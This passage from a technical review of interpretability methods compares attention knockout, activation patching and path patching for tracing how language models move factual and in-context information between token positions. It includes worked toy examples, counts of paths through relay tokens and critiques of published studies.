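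Early MLPs mattered most in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, in line with the 2023 result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, removing early attention also caused a large drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models keep many of their facts in early attention layers. However, the results don't divide consistently by model family, since LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention and one of the larger DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. Early attention at this position could also have a simpler role, such as gathering the earlier pieces of the name, without which the MLPs would process the wrong subject. Blocking only the edges between the subject's own tokens would be a more specific test.

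Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied how much processing the subject needs before the model can answer in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They used activation patching on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). In a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors at the subject after a given layer, so that all later layers received the same version. On average, the model could still answer correctly when they froze the subject after layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen3. This fits the idea that enrichment happens early, and shows that the subject vectors can contain enough information for a correct answer well before the last position reads them.

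Hochman and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject has to pass through. This set typically had about six members in Llama and eight in Qwen3, counting the embedding. It skipped at least one layer in 33% of the Llama cases and 79% of the Qwen3 cases. In about 80% of cases in both models, they also found a different, deeper set of layers that produced the same answer. They say it is unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives without an intervention. If the models do, ablating one group of MLPs would lead researchers to underestimate how widely the model stores a fact.

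Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether enrichment and extraction are separate stages. They supplied the finished subject vector from the layer where it was good enough upward, but put a different person's vectors in the layers below. Llama then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen3 in 56.1%. Hochman and colleagues conclude that later tokens often also use the subject's vectors from earlier layers. The wrong person's information may also have interfered with the answer, raising the failure rate above what losing those earlier vectors alone would cause.

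### Prompts in other languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues repeated the knockout on three multilingual models in up to eleven languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) have the same basic layout as GPT-2. The third model, mT5 (3.7 billion), reads the prompt with a separate encoder, so they blocked the edges from the encoder's tokens to the decoder's final position. Each window covered about 18% of the layers, as in the 2023 study.

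The late subject stage appeared in all three models, with similar curves across languages, but the early stage changed. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject tokens had the largest effect in early layers but still had some effect up to the top layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect of blocking these tokens peaked twice, once early and once late. The last position therefore still needs information from outside the subject after the subject stage has begun.

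That information may include more than the relation, because the model also has to answer in the right language. Fierro and colleagues note that knockout alone can't determine the path of the relation, so they also used activation patching. They took the vector at the last position from one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and inserted it at the same layer into a run on another, such as "The language spoken in Germany is". At certain middle layers, the model often answered "Berlin", so the inserted vector evidently specified that the answer should be a capital, but not yet which country's. At later layers the answer became "Paris", so by then the vector contained the answer itself. Patching provides better evidence for relation transfer than knockout does, because it identifies what the last position has received.

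When the two prompts were in different languages, the results suggested a further stage. In XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the relation reached the last position first, followed by information about the output language just before extraction. In mT5, the two arrived at about the same time. The language information might explain some of the late peak in EuroLLM.

The extraction step also changed. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs at the last position extracted the answer for most languages, often without an earlier extraction by attention. Attention still dominated extraction for English. In mT5, the attention from the decoder to the encoder performed most of the extraction.

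In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, on prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They marked the relation words by hand instead of counting every non-subject token as part of the relation, so their knockout tests relation transfer more specifically. Using windows of six layers, they found that blocking the last position's attention to either the subject or the relation words reduced the answer's probability in layers 10 to 20. The results were similar in English and the other languages. They confirm that information from both sources reaches the last position directly, but in the same broad range of layers, without the clear separation seen in GPT-2.

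Vocabulary projection gave some evidence that the relation peaks before the answer within that range, although the layers where they appear overlap. The relation word was the top token at the last position in 43% of English prompts at layer 16, compared with 33% of prompts in other languages. Correct English answers became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21.

The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly, so similar knockout curves don't imply similar performance. Lu and colleagues also ablated the five attention heads that mattered most for each type of fact in English. This sharply reduced accuracy on non-English prompts the model had been answering correctly, but made almost no difference on those it had been getting wrong. This suggests the model had failed to use these heads on the prompts it got wrong.

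The two multilingual studies differ on when the model determines the output language. Fierro and colleagues found that the last position received the language before the answer. In Lu and colleagues' projections for correctly answered Japanese prompts, the English answer ranked first at around layer 21, and the Japanese answer replaced it only in the last layers. The difference may come from the models, since XGLM and EuroLLM were built to be multilingual and Llama learned mostly from English text. It may also come from the methods, because Fierro and colleagues changed the vectors, while Lu and colleagues only decoded them.

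### Questions with several answers

A question such as "List three cities from China" has many correct answers, and the model must also avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for lists of cities in a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor. They analysed only lists with three correct answers, which left about 70% of the countries but no more than 15% of the artists and actors.

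They first projected the outputs of attention and MLPs at the last position onto the vocabulary. In the middle layers, attention mostly promoted the subject itself, so it would favour "China" over "Beijing". From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs promoted all three answers, including any the model had already given. From around layer 28, both attention and the MLPs suppressed the answers already given.

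Yan and Jia then used a knockout to connect the two kinds of sublayer. They set the attention weights from the last position to the subject to zero in all heads and layers, and measured how the MLP outputs changed. The MLPs promoted the answers less, which shows that they had been using information attention brought from the subject. Blocking attention to the previous answers weakened the suppression of those answers, as expected, but also weakened the promotion of new ones. After writing "Beijing", the model apparently uses that token as a further clue to "Shanghai".

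The results are therefore still consistent with a direct route from the subject to the last position, but what happens at that position differs from the 2023 account. Attention mainly brings in information about the subject, and MLPs at the last position are mostly responsible for turning it into answers. The results for city lists were closer to the 2023 account, because attention promoted the answers more clearly than it did for songs and films. Yan and Jia caution that it is hard to tell where a model recalls a fact and where it amplifies one it has already recalled. Because they blocked every layer at once, their experiment also can't test whether the relation arrives before the subject.

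When Yan and Jia blocked the last position from attending to itself, the MLPs in the final layers promoted the answers more strongly than they did without the knockout. Yan and Jia suggest that the MLPs were compensating for the missing input. If so, the output after any knockout can make a connection look less important than it is in a normal run.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Many applications search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), so the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) examined this in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, using Llama-2 7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. They took 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", and had GPT-4 write five short passages to go before each one. The answer, here "Dublin", appeared exactly once in the passages.

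| Tokens that the last position can't read | Llama-2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| the subject, with no passages in the prompt | 95% drop | nearly 60% drop |
| the subject in the question, with passages | under 5% drop | under 5% drop |
| the answer in the passages | 20% drop | 25% drop |

Without the passages, both models depended heavily on the subject, just as GPT-2 and GPT-J had. With the passages, the late subject stage almost disappeared. (A shorter paper on the same work, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), attributes the 20% and 25% drops to the subject, but the fuller paper assigns them to the answer token.)

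Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut" and make very little use of what they remember. The knockout clearly shows a change of route, but it doesn't establish that the models make so little use of memory. Wadhwa and colleagues blocked only the subject in the question, but the passages also contained the name. In their example, the first passage says that Boland was born in Dublin, so information about Boland could still reach the last position from there. Blocking the answer token left at least three-quarters of the probability in place, so the models must have had another way to reach "Dublin", either through neighbouring tokens that already carried information from it or through memory. The prompt also told the models to use the supplied information and not their prior knowledge. Separating copying from recall would require blocking every mention of the subject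 and the answer, or using passages that contradict what the model remembers.

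## What blocking edges shows that activation patching does not

Before attention knockout, Meng and colleagues studied factual recall in GPT-2 with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing finds internal states that can restore the right answer after the prompt has been damaged. Geva and colleagues contrast this with knockout, which tests "where critical information propagates rather than where it is located".

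The methods also support different claims. Activation patching shows that a state is sufficient for the answer when copying it into a damaged run restores the answer, while attention knockout shows that a connection is necessary when removing it ruins the answer. Both conclusions depend on the rest of the run, and a state or connection can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse.

### Causal tracing

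Meng and colleagues ran each prompt three times. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they first ran the model normally, got "Seattle", and saved the vector at every position after every layer. In the second run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, so that the model would probably lose the answer. The third run used the same noise, but at one position and one layer they put the saved vector back and let the model continue from there. The *indirect effect* of that vector is the probability it recovers:

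$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The effect probably peaks there because the vector contains information from the whole name by then, and little information from the noisy version has reached the last position. Restoring vectors at the last position also had strong effects in the final layers, which is unsurprising because those vectors already contain most of the answer.

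Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. They tested the MLPs' role directly by holding the MLP outputs at that token in their noisy state, and found that restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped. They had less evidence for the copying step. Attention outputs mattered at the last position, but nobody had cut the connection between the subject and that position.

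Geva and colleagues filled this gap with knockout experiments on the same 48-layer model. Blocking the last position from reading the subject did the most damage in the middle and upper layers. This is compatible with the peak at layer 15, because information can be in place at the subject many layers before the last position reads it.

Later work has mostly replaced the noise with a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this because causal tracing results depend heavily on the amount of noise.

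### A fact written in layer 5 and read in layer 20

Suppose a 24-layer model completes "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and each landmark is a single token. Only two components affect which city the model predicts. In layer 5, an MLP looks up the city and writes it at the landmark token. In layer 20, an attention head at "in" reads the city from there.

Suppose we run the model on the Colosseum prompt and intervene in one layer at a time. Patching replaces a vector at the end of that layer with one from the Louvre run, while the knockout blocks that layer's edge from the landmark to "in".

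| Layer | Copy the landmark's vector | Copy the vector at "in" | Block "in" from reading the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| 20 | Rome | Paris | answer lost |
| 21–24 | Rome | Paris | Rome |

None of the columns shows that the lookup happens in layer 5. If the copied vector comes from before layer 5, that layer's MLP receives "Louvre" and looks up Paris, so the answer changes just as it does when the vector comes from after layer 5. To find the lookup, a researcher would have to copy the MLP outputs alone, and only layer 5's would change the answer. A knockout can't detect it, because the lookup happens within one position and no information crosses an edge.

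All three columns reveal layer 20. With patching, the landmark's vector stops mattering in the same layer where the vector at "in" starts to matter. The knockout shows that this is the only layer where the model needs the edge. In this simple case, patching both positions gives the timing as well as blocking does.

However, the handover doesn't prove that the city went directly from one position to the other. In a second version of the model, "is" acts as a relay token. It reads the city from the landmark in layer 12, and "in" reads the city from "is" in layer 20. In a third version, "in" reads the city from both the landmark and "is" in layer 20, and either source is enough.

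| Intervention | Direct read | Relay through "is" | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the landmark's vector | Paris up to layer 19 | Paris up to layer 11 | Paris up to layer 11, conflicting cities in 12–19 |
| Copy the vector at "is" | no change | Paris in layers 12–19 | conflicting cities in 12–19 |
| Copy the vector at "in" | Paris from layer 20 | Paris from layer 20 | Paris from layer 20 |
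| Block "in" from the landmark | answer lost in layer 20 | no change | no change |
| Block "in" from "is" | no change | answer lost in layer 20 | no change |
| Block "in" from both | answer lost in layer 20 | answer lost in layer 20 | answer lost in layer 20 |

In the relay version, someone who patches only the landmark and "in" would see a gap from layer 12 to layer 19, where patching either vector leaves the answer unchanged. The city must therefore be at another position during those layers. But if "is" read from the landmark in layer 19, the gap would shrink to one layer. Real models spread most transfers over several layers, so a gap that short would be easy to miss. Blocking the edge from the landmark to "in" separates the direct read from the relayed one however close together the layers are.

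Knockout can miss redundancy, as in the third version, where blocking either edge alone has no effect. Someone who tested the edges one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Patching either source would give the model two conflicting cities, which would normally change the probabilities. Knockout can reveal the redundancy only if it blocks both edges together.

### Both methods on one model

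Khan and colleagues applied both methods to Laya, the model from the earlier knockout example that scores each option at a marker token. Laya is an encoder, so its tokens can attend to both earlier and later text. When they moved each name onto another option's description, their fine-tuned version followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. They call this the name shortcut.

Blocking the edges from names to markers in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original names. Khan and colleagues identified the important components using two sets of options and kept two others for testing. On the test sets, the model followed the description in 23.1% of conflicts without the block and 77.5% with it, so the block made the model choose by description rather than just disrupting its answers.

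Blocking these edges one layer at a time reduced the shortcut by at least five points only in layers 13, 16, 17 and 20, and by far the most in layer 16.

For the patching experiment, they saved vectors from the run with the original names and copied them into the run with the swapped names. They measured the *margin*, which is the score of the correctly described option minus that of its best competitor:

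$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\text{patched margin} - \text{swapped margin}}{\text{original margin} - \text{swapped margin}}$$

A value of 1 means that the copied vectors completely undid the swap, and 0 means that they had no effect. On the sets of options used for selection, the results were:

| Vectors copied after layer | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| markers | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
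| names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

This is the handover from the toy model, spread over several layers. Restoring the markers after layer 12 is useless because later layers still copy information from the swapped names into them. After layer 16 most of this copying is done, so restoring the markers fixes most of the decision, while restoring the names helps less and less. On the test sets the handover was a little slower, and restoring the markers scored 0.14 after layer 15 and 0.70 after layer 16.

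The two methods agree quite closely on which layers matter. Restoration at the markers jumps at layers 13 and 16, and both layers also stood out when Khan and colleagues blocked one layer at a time. After layer 16, restoring the markers recovers 0.90 of the margin and restoring the names recovers 0.56. These values add up to well over 1, so they aren't shares of a fixed amount of information. Restored markers already contain most of what the decision needs, and restored names can still correct the markers, which attend to them again in layers 17 and 20.

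### What only the knockout found in Laya

Copying vectors at the description tokens, the question, or the text to be judged restored almost nothing in any layer. The descriptions were worded the same in both runs, so the patch had little to change there, and the result doesn't show that the model ignores them. As Heimersheim and Nanda emphasize, patching only traces the difference between two prompts.

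Blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions made the model follow the name even more often, so the knockout did detect the descriptions' influence.

This matters most for a version of Laya that Khan and colleagues trained partly on examples with misleading or meaningless names. The model still uses the names, and the training has mostly taught it to give the descriptions more weight. It followed the name on only 11.2% of the conflict questions, which made the habit seem to be gone, but the rate rose to 55.9% when they blocked the edges from descriptions to markers in layers 14 to 17. They found the same in a second model trained this way. In all five versions they tested, blocking the edges from names to markers in the same layers made the model follow the name less often, although in the original public release the rate only fell from 54.1% to 28.1%.

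The control edges had little effect in any four-layer window, changing the shortcut by at most 5.9 points. The names might also have reached the markers through the description tokens, but blocking the descriptions from reading the names in all 28 layers left the shortcut at 71.6%, so that relay isn't needed. (The general rules for controls come later.)

In one control, blocking attention from the markers to the text in every layer left accuracy with the original names at 90.3%, even though the model needs the text to judge it. The names and descriptions can still attend to the text, so they probably pass on the relevant information. Patching couldn't have shown this because the text was also the same in both runs.

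### Edges compared with heads

Khan and colleagues also replaced the output of each of the model's 448 heads with its average, one head at a time. Replacing a single head reduced the shortcut by at most 8.8 points. The ten most influential heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect, and removing all ten reduced the shortcut on the test sets only from 75.0% to 66.9%. Removing ten random heads reduced it to 73.6%.

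A head's attention to the names didn't predict the effect of ablating it (the correlation across heads was 0.01). The second most influential head puts almost none of its attention on the names, so it must affect the shortcut in some other way. Across four-layer windows, average attention to the names predicted the effect of blocking much better, with a correlation of 0.73, although these windows overlap.

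Layer 16 shows the sharpest contrast. Blocking only its edges from names to markers lowered the shortcut by 41.2 points, but ablating every head in the layer didn't lower it by even five. The layer also contains heads that counteract the name's influence, so removing all the heads at once probably cancels much of the effect. A researcher relying on layer ablation would have picked layer 12, where the shortcut fell the most, to 54.7%, but accuracy also dropped to 85.0%.

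### Failed predictions and limits

Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions before running the experiments, and nine of them failed. They expected the markers to read names in the first third of the network, where blocking would cut the shortcut by at least 15 points. Blocking there cut it by at most 0.6 points. They also wrongly expected ten heads to account for at least half of the effect and the markers to depend on direct access to the text. Their prediction about when patched markers would restore the decision was among the three that held.

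The failures make it less likely that the researchers just found what they were looking for. But they also mean that the researchers developed their account of layers 14 to 17 after seeing the data, so the test on separate sets of options is important. No outside party recorded when the predictions were made.

The data are a more serious limit. One language model wrote and labelled all the questions, though a second model agreed with 94 to 99% of the labels. The questions use only four sets of options, and the inputs average 101 tokens. All the models tested are versions of Laya. Information may take a different route in longer documents, or in a model such as GPT-2, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Name patching also left out 14% of the options, because their old and new names had different numbers of tokens.

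### What patching can establish

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations, partly because patching can run in two directions. *Denoising* copies vectors from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't, and tests whether they are sufficient to restore that answer. *Noising* copies vectors the other way and tests whether the ones they replace were necessary. A knockout resembles noising because it starts from a working run and breaks part of it.

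The choice of direction matters when components depend on each other. If the answer requires both A and B, restoring only one has no effect, so denoising them one at a time misses both, while noising finds both. If either A or B is enough, denoising finds both and noising misses them. Knockouts, like noising, miss a connection when another is enough on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda also mention backup components, which become active when another part fails. In one study they cite, these made up for about 70% of the failed part's contribution. A knockout can therefore make a connection that the model normally relies on look much less important than it is.

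Laya shows how much a model's need for an edge depends on what other information it can use. On the full set of 951 questions with their original names, blocking the edges from names to markers in every layer barely changed accuracy, from 86.4% to 86.3%. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, the same block cut accuracy from 83.8% to 12.7%, so the model could do without the edges only because it could use the descriptions instead.

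The opposite error is to treat a successful patch as proof that the model needed the patched part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to papers that call such a part "the mechanism", because other parts may be equally sufficient. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives a clear example from a small transformer trained to copy tokens. Supplying clean keys and values to the second layer's attention fully restored performance on one kind of copying, but removing that attention had little effect because the first layer had already written the answer.

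*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains the mismatch with a little algebra. Suppose that a component adds $\beta\,\alpha(x)$ to the output on prompt $x$. Copying its activation from prompt A into a run on prompt B changes the output by

$$\beta\,\big(\alpha(x_A) - \alpha(x_B)\big),$$

while removing the component changes it by $\beta\,\alpha(x_B)$ in size. If the component adds 3 on both prompts, patching has no effect but removal costs 3. If it adds 3 on prompt A and nothing on prompt B, patching changes the output by 3 and removal does nothing. Without further assumptions, neither effect puts a limit on the other. The theorem concerns removing parts of a model's weights, but the same reasoning applies to information that crosses an attention edge.

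### Normal routes and fallback routes

Patching can also be the better guide to what a model normally does. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. They used pairs of images with the same question but different answers. At each layer, they copied the vectors of the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token from one run into the other.

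When Qwen3-VL-4B had to recognize an object, patching the question tokens had no effect in any layer, so information must have passed directly from the image tokens to the last token. When the model had to say how two objects were placed, the influence moved in the middle layers from the image tokens to the question tokens, which acted as relays. Patching alone was enough to find both the route and the timing.

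Salazar and colleagues then blocked the direct route. The models switched to the route through the question tokens and still performed well. Someone who had only the knockout result might have concluded that the direct route was unimportant, even though the models normally used it. The researchers write that such interventions can show "what models could do rather than what they normally do".

### What a connection carries

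A knockout removes everything a target position reads from a source position, so it can't show which part of that information mattered. With patching, the researcher can choose a second prompt that differs in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a pair of prompts about the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country. Copying vectors between the runs on these two prompts shows where the model determines which kind of fact to recall.

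Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used both methods on the same connection. They trained ten-layer transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit at position D. For example, 100 is written 64 in base 16, so the digit at position 0 is 4 and the digit at position 1 is 6. The formula is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The intermediate result $N/B^D$ can be decoded very accurately from the vector at the token for D. This might suggest that the model does the division at this token and passes the result from there to the output.

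Blocking the output positions from reading the D token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but extending the block down to layer 1 reduced it to 35.1%. The output therefore depended on this connection in the early layers, but the knockout couldn't show whether the connection carried the result of the division or only the requested position.

To find out, they kept the connection and changed what it carried. They replaced the D token's keys and values with those from a second prompt, let only the output positions read them, and left the token's own vector unchanged. When the second prompt had a different N or B, the model still gave its original answer every time. When only D was different, it gave the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The connection therefore carries the digit position but not the result of the division at that token.

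### Patching edges

Darade and Thorat's experiment patches edges, so patching and knockout differ in more than whether they test positions or connections. Patching can replace what a connection carries, while a knockout removes it.

The wider approach is usually called *path patching*. *Interpretability in the Wild* used it to measure how one attention head directly affects another component. The procedure changes the first head's output while holding all other heads at their original values, and records what reaches the receiving component. It then reruns the model with only that component changed. Holding the other heads fixed removes every route that passes through them. In the toy model, this procedure could distinguish a direct read from a relay through "is".

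In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended this to any set of paths through a network. A researcher names the paths that are supposed to matter and feeds all the others a different input. If only the named paths matter, the output should hardly change. They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The paths in the simplest version explained only 28.2% of the effect, and adding more paths raised this to 48.6%. Knocking out the main edges would show that they matter, but not how much of the behaviour they leave unexplained.

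Edge patching can also separate the effect of a head's attention weights from the effect of the values they multiply. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) replaces the whole contribution that a group of tokens makes to a later position, including the weights, so it notes that the effect can come from a change in attention, a change in the information, or both. One patch in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* replaces only the values and keeps the original weights, which isolates the effect of the changed information.

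Testing every edge this way would take a very large number of runs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects from gradients instead. It scores a cross-position edge separately for its query, key and value. An edge can help at one position and hurt at another, so summing its scores over all positions can hide its importance. When GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years, keeping the positions separate gave equally accurate circuits with far fewer edges.

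All these methods need a second prompt whose tokens line up with those of the first. This is easy with "Louvre" and "Colosseum" if each is a single token, but harder with ordinary text. Haklay and colleagues address this by labelling stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt can correspond to "Black Plague" in another. A knockout needs only one prompt, so it can be used on text that has no suitable counterpart.

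## Relay tokens, layer windows and leaks around a block

Information can usually get from one position to another without the blocked edge. The target may read from the source in an earlier or later layer, or a relay token may collect the information and pass it on. Geva and colleagues call this *leakage*, and it makes a knockout that has no effect hard to interpret.

### Every path through a small model

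Take a model with four layers and the three-token prompt "Louvre is in". "Louvre" is the source, "in" is the target, and "is" can act as a relay. Information can change position only along an attention edge, and twelve edges matter here:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" reads "Louvre" (direct) | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
| "is" reads "Louvre" (collecting) | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
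| "in" reads "is" (passing on) | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |

A direct path uses a single D edge. A relayed path uses a C edge and then a P edge in a later layer, because each head reads the previous layer's output vectors. C4 can't start a relayed path because no layer comes after it, and P1 can't complete one because "is" holds no information from other tokens yet. This leaves four direct paths and six relayed ones: C1→P2, C1→P3, C1→P4, C2→P3, C2→P4 and C3→P4.

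| Blocked edges | Direct paths left | Relayed paths left | Further cuts that close everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer: D2 | D1, D3, D4 | all six | D1, D3, D4, C1, C2, C3 |
| a window: D2, D3 | D1, D4 | all six | D1, D4, C1, C2, C3 |
| all layers: D1 to D4 | none | all six | C1, C2, C3 |
| a window, for every reader: D2, D3, C2, C3 | D1, D4 | C1→P2, C1→P3, C1→P4 | D1, D4, C1 |

A knockout with a single target blocks only D edges, so it leaves every relayed path open however many layers it covers. Closing those paths takes at least three more cuts. Cutting C1, C2 and C3 stops "is" from collecting anything it could still pass on, while cutting P2, P3 and P4 stops it from passing on what it collects. Cutting C1, P3 and P4 also works, because anything "is" collects after layer 1 then comes too late to be passed on.

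Cutting the C edges is usually the more specific test, because cutting the P edges also removes everything else that "is" supplies. Combined with an all-layer block on the D edges, cutting the P edges would leave "in" with almost nothing to attend to but itself.

In a real model the number of paths grows quickly. With $n$ layers and $m$ tokens between the source and the target, a path through $k$ relay tokens needs $k+1$ crossings, each in a later layer than the one before. The total is

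$$\sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\binom{n}{k+1} = \binom{n+m}{m+1}$$

For four layers and one token in between, this gives the ten paths above. In "Beats Music is owned by", two tokens stand between "Music" and "by", so the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL allow 19,600 paths. A nine-layer window on the direct edge blocks nine of them. The count doesn't measure how much information each path carries, and a trained model may use only a few. A knockout alone doesn't show which ones.

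### Window size in factual recall

Geva and colleagues repeated the factual-recall experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Information from the relation still arrived before information from the subject, and wider windows caused larger drops in probability.

The exception was the single-layer block on the relation in GPT-2, which had no significant effect at any depth. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes information about the relation in several layers.

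Relay tokens are an unlikely explanation for this exception. The block covered every token outside the subject except the last position, so few relays were left. In prompts that start with the subject, the subject tokens come before the relation and so cannot read it. More probably, the last position reads the relation in several neighbouring layers and does not need any single one of them. Khan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Laya, where no single-layer block matched the effect of a four-layer window.

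The effect grows with window size for two possible reasons. A wider window blocks more direct paths, so less information leaks through. It also disrupts more of the model's ordinary processing. Geva and colleagues give this second explanation, arguing that the model can't contextualize the input properly when more edges are missing. The two causes can't be told apart by the size of the drop.

### When a block has no effect

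Geva and colleagues list leakage as a limitation of their method. They say that blocking a range of layers makes it less likely, and that they were looking for critical edges, "which are still critical even if such leakage occurs".

The second reply holds when a block makes the answer worse. Leakage can only help preserve the answer, so if the answer still gets worse, the model depended on information from the blocked edges. The measured drop then probably understates how much the model depends on the source. This assumes that the drop comes from missing information and not from the block disturbing the remaining attention weights.

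The reply doesn't help when a block has no effect. The model may not need the source, or it may need the source and reach it another way. A sliding window can miss even a direct connection the model needs. Suppose the last position reads the subject in layers 25 and 35 of a 48-layer model, and either read is enough. No nine-layer window covers both layers, so the curve stays flat. A 13-layer window covers both when its centre is at layer 29, 30 or 31, so the curve drops at those layers even though no transfer happens there.

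*Cumulative blocking* can help to sort out such cases. The researcher blocks the first layer, then the first two, and so on to the top. A second series starts from the last layer and extends the block downwards. For a 48-layer model with all relays closed, the results would look like this:

| How the target uses the source | Single-layer blocks that lose the answer | Nine-layer windows that lose it (centre) | Upward block loses it on reaching | Downward block loses it on reaching |
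|---|---|---|---|---|
| one read, in layer 30 | 30 | 26–34 | layer 30 | layer 30 |
| reads in 25 and 35, either enough | none | none | layer 35 | layer 25 |
| reads in 25 and 35, both needed | 25 and 35 | 21–29 and 31–39 | layer 25 | layer 35 |

When two reads are redundant, the answer disappears only once both are blocked, so a block extended upward through the layers has to reach the later read, and one extended downward has to reach the earlier read. When the model needs both reads, blocking either one removes the answer, so the upward block only has to reach the earlier read and the downward block the later one.

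Relays require a different test, which blocks the direct edges in every layer and leaves only the relayed paths. If the model still uses the source, it must be getting the information through a relay. If the answer disappears, the relays can't replace the direct route. In Laya, the rate of following an option's name fell to about 4% when the markers couldn't read the names in any layer, so the remaining routes carried very little information. Khan and colleagues' other test gives weaker evidence against a relay. It blocked a suspected relay but left the direct edges open, so it shows only that the model could do without the relay while it had direct access.

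### Subject information in the relation tokens

In factual recall, the obvious candidates for relay tokens are the words between the subject and the last position. In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the word "sport" could read from "Jordan" and pass "basketball" to the last position. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found evidence for this in some attention heads.

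They split each head's output at the last position by source token, then projected each part onto the vocabulary to see which words it promoted. In Pythia-2.8B, some heads' output came almost entirely from the relation tokens. For "plays the sport of", these heads promoted many sports, with little preference for the right one.

In the larger Pythia-6.9B, heads of this kind often did favour the right answer. One head in layer 26 promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation tokens. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had already copied the athlete's sport to the word "sport".

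To test this, they blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens (the C edges of the small model). The head in layer 26 then promoted the same set of sports whoever the athlete was, so it must have been getting its information about the athlete through a relay. They examined only what the head promoted, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's final answer depended on this route.

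In a second experiment, Chughtai and colleagues studied six *mixed heads*, which read from both the subject and the relation. They blocked attention to the subject from every relation token except the last, then measured how highly the relation part of each head's output ranked the correct answer. Across 18 comparisons, three prompts for each head, the answer's rank fell by an average of 167 places, which they interpret as evidence of substantial relaying.

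That average is misleading because nearly all of it comes from one head on one prompt, where the answer fell from rank 22,594 to 25,454 and was never close to being the top prediction. Without that case, the average drop is nine places, and the median drop over all 18 cases is two. The rank got worse in 11 cases, stayed the same in four and improved in three. The clearest case is a head in layer 21 on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Italy" dropped from first place to 78th. Some heads evidently rely on relayed information, but the experiment doesn't show a large effect across mixed heads.

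The finding still complicates the 2023 knockout results. When the last position is blocked from reading the subject, it may still get some information about the subject from the relation tokens. Blocking the relation tokens may remove that information along with the relation. Splitting a head's output by source token has the same weakness. Chughtai and colleagues warn that this method could mislead in longer prompts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens.

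### Label words in worked examples

Relays seem to play a larger part in *in-context learning*, where a prompt contains a few solved examples and the model must continue the pattern. A prompt might give a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review followed by "Sentiment:". In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the label words ("Positive" and "Negative") collect information from the examples in early layers, and that the last position reads it from them in later layers.

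They tested the collecting step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four text-classification datasets, using 1,000 inputs and one example per class. They zeroed the attention weights from each label word to all earlier tokens, in either the first five layers or the last five. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen non-label words.

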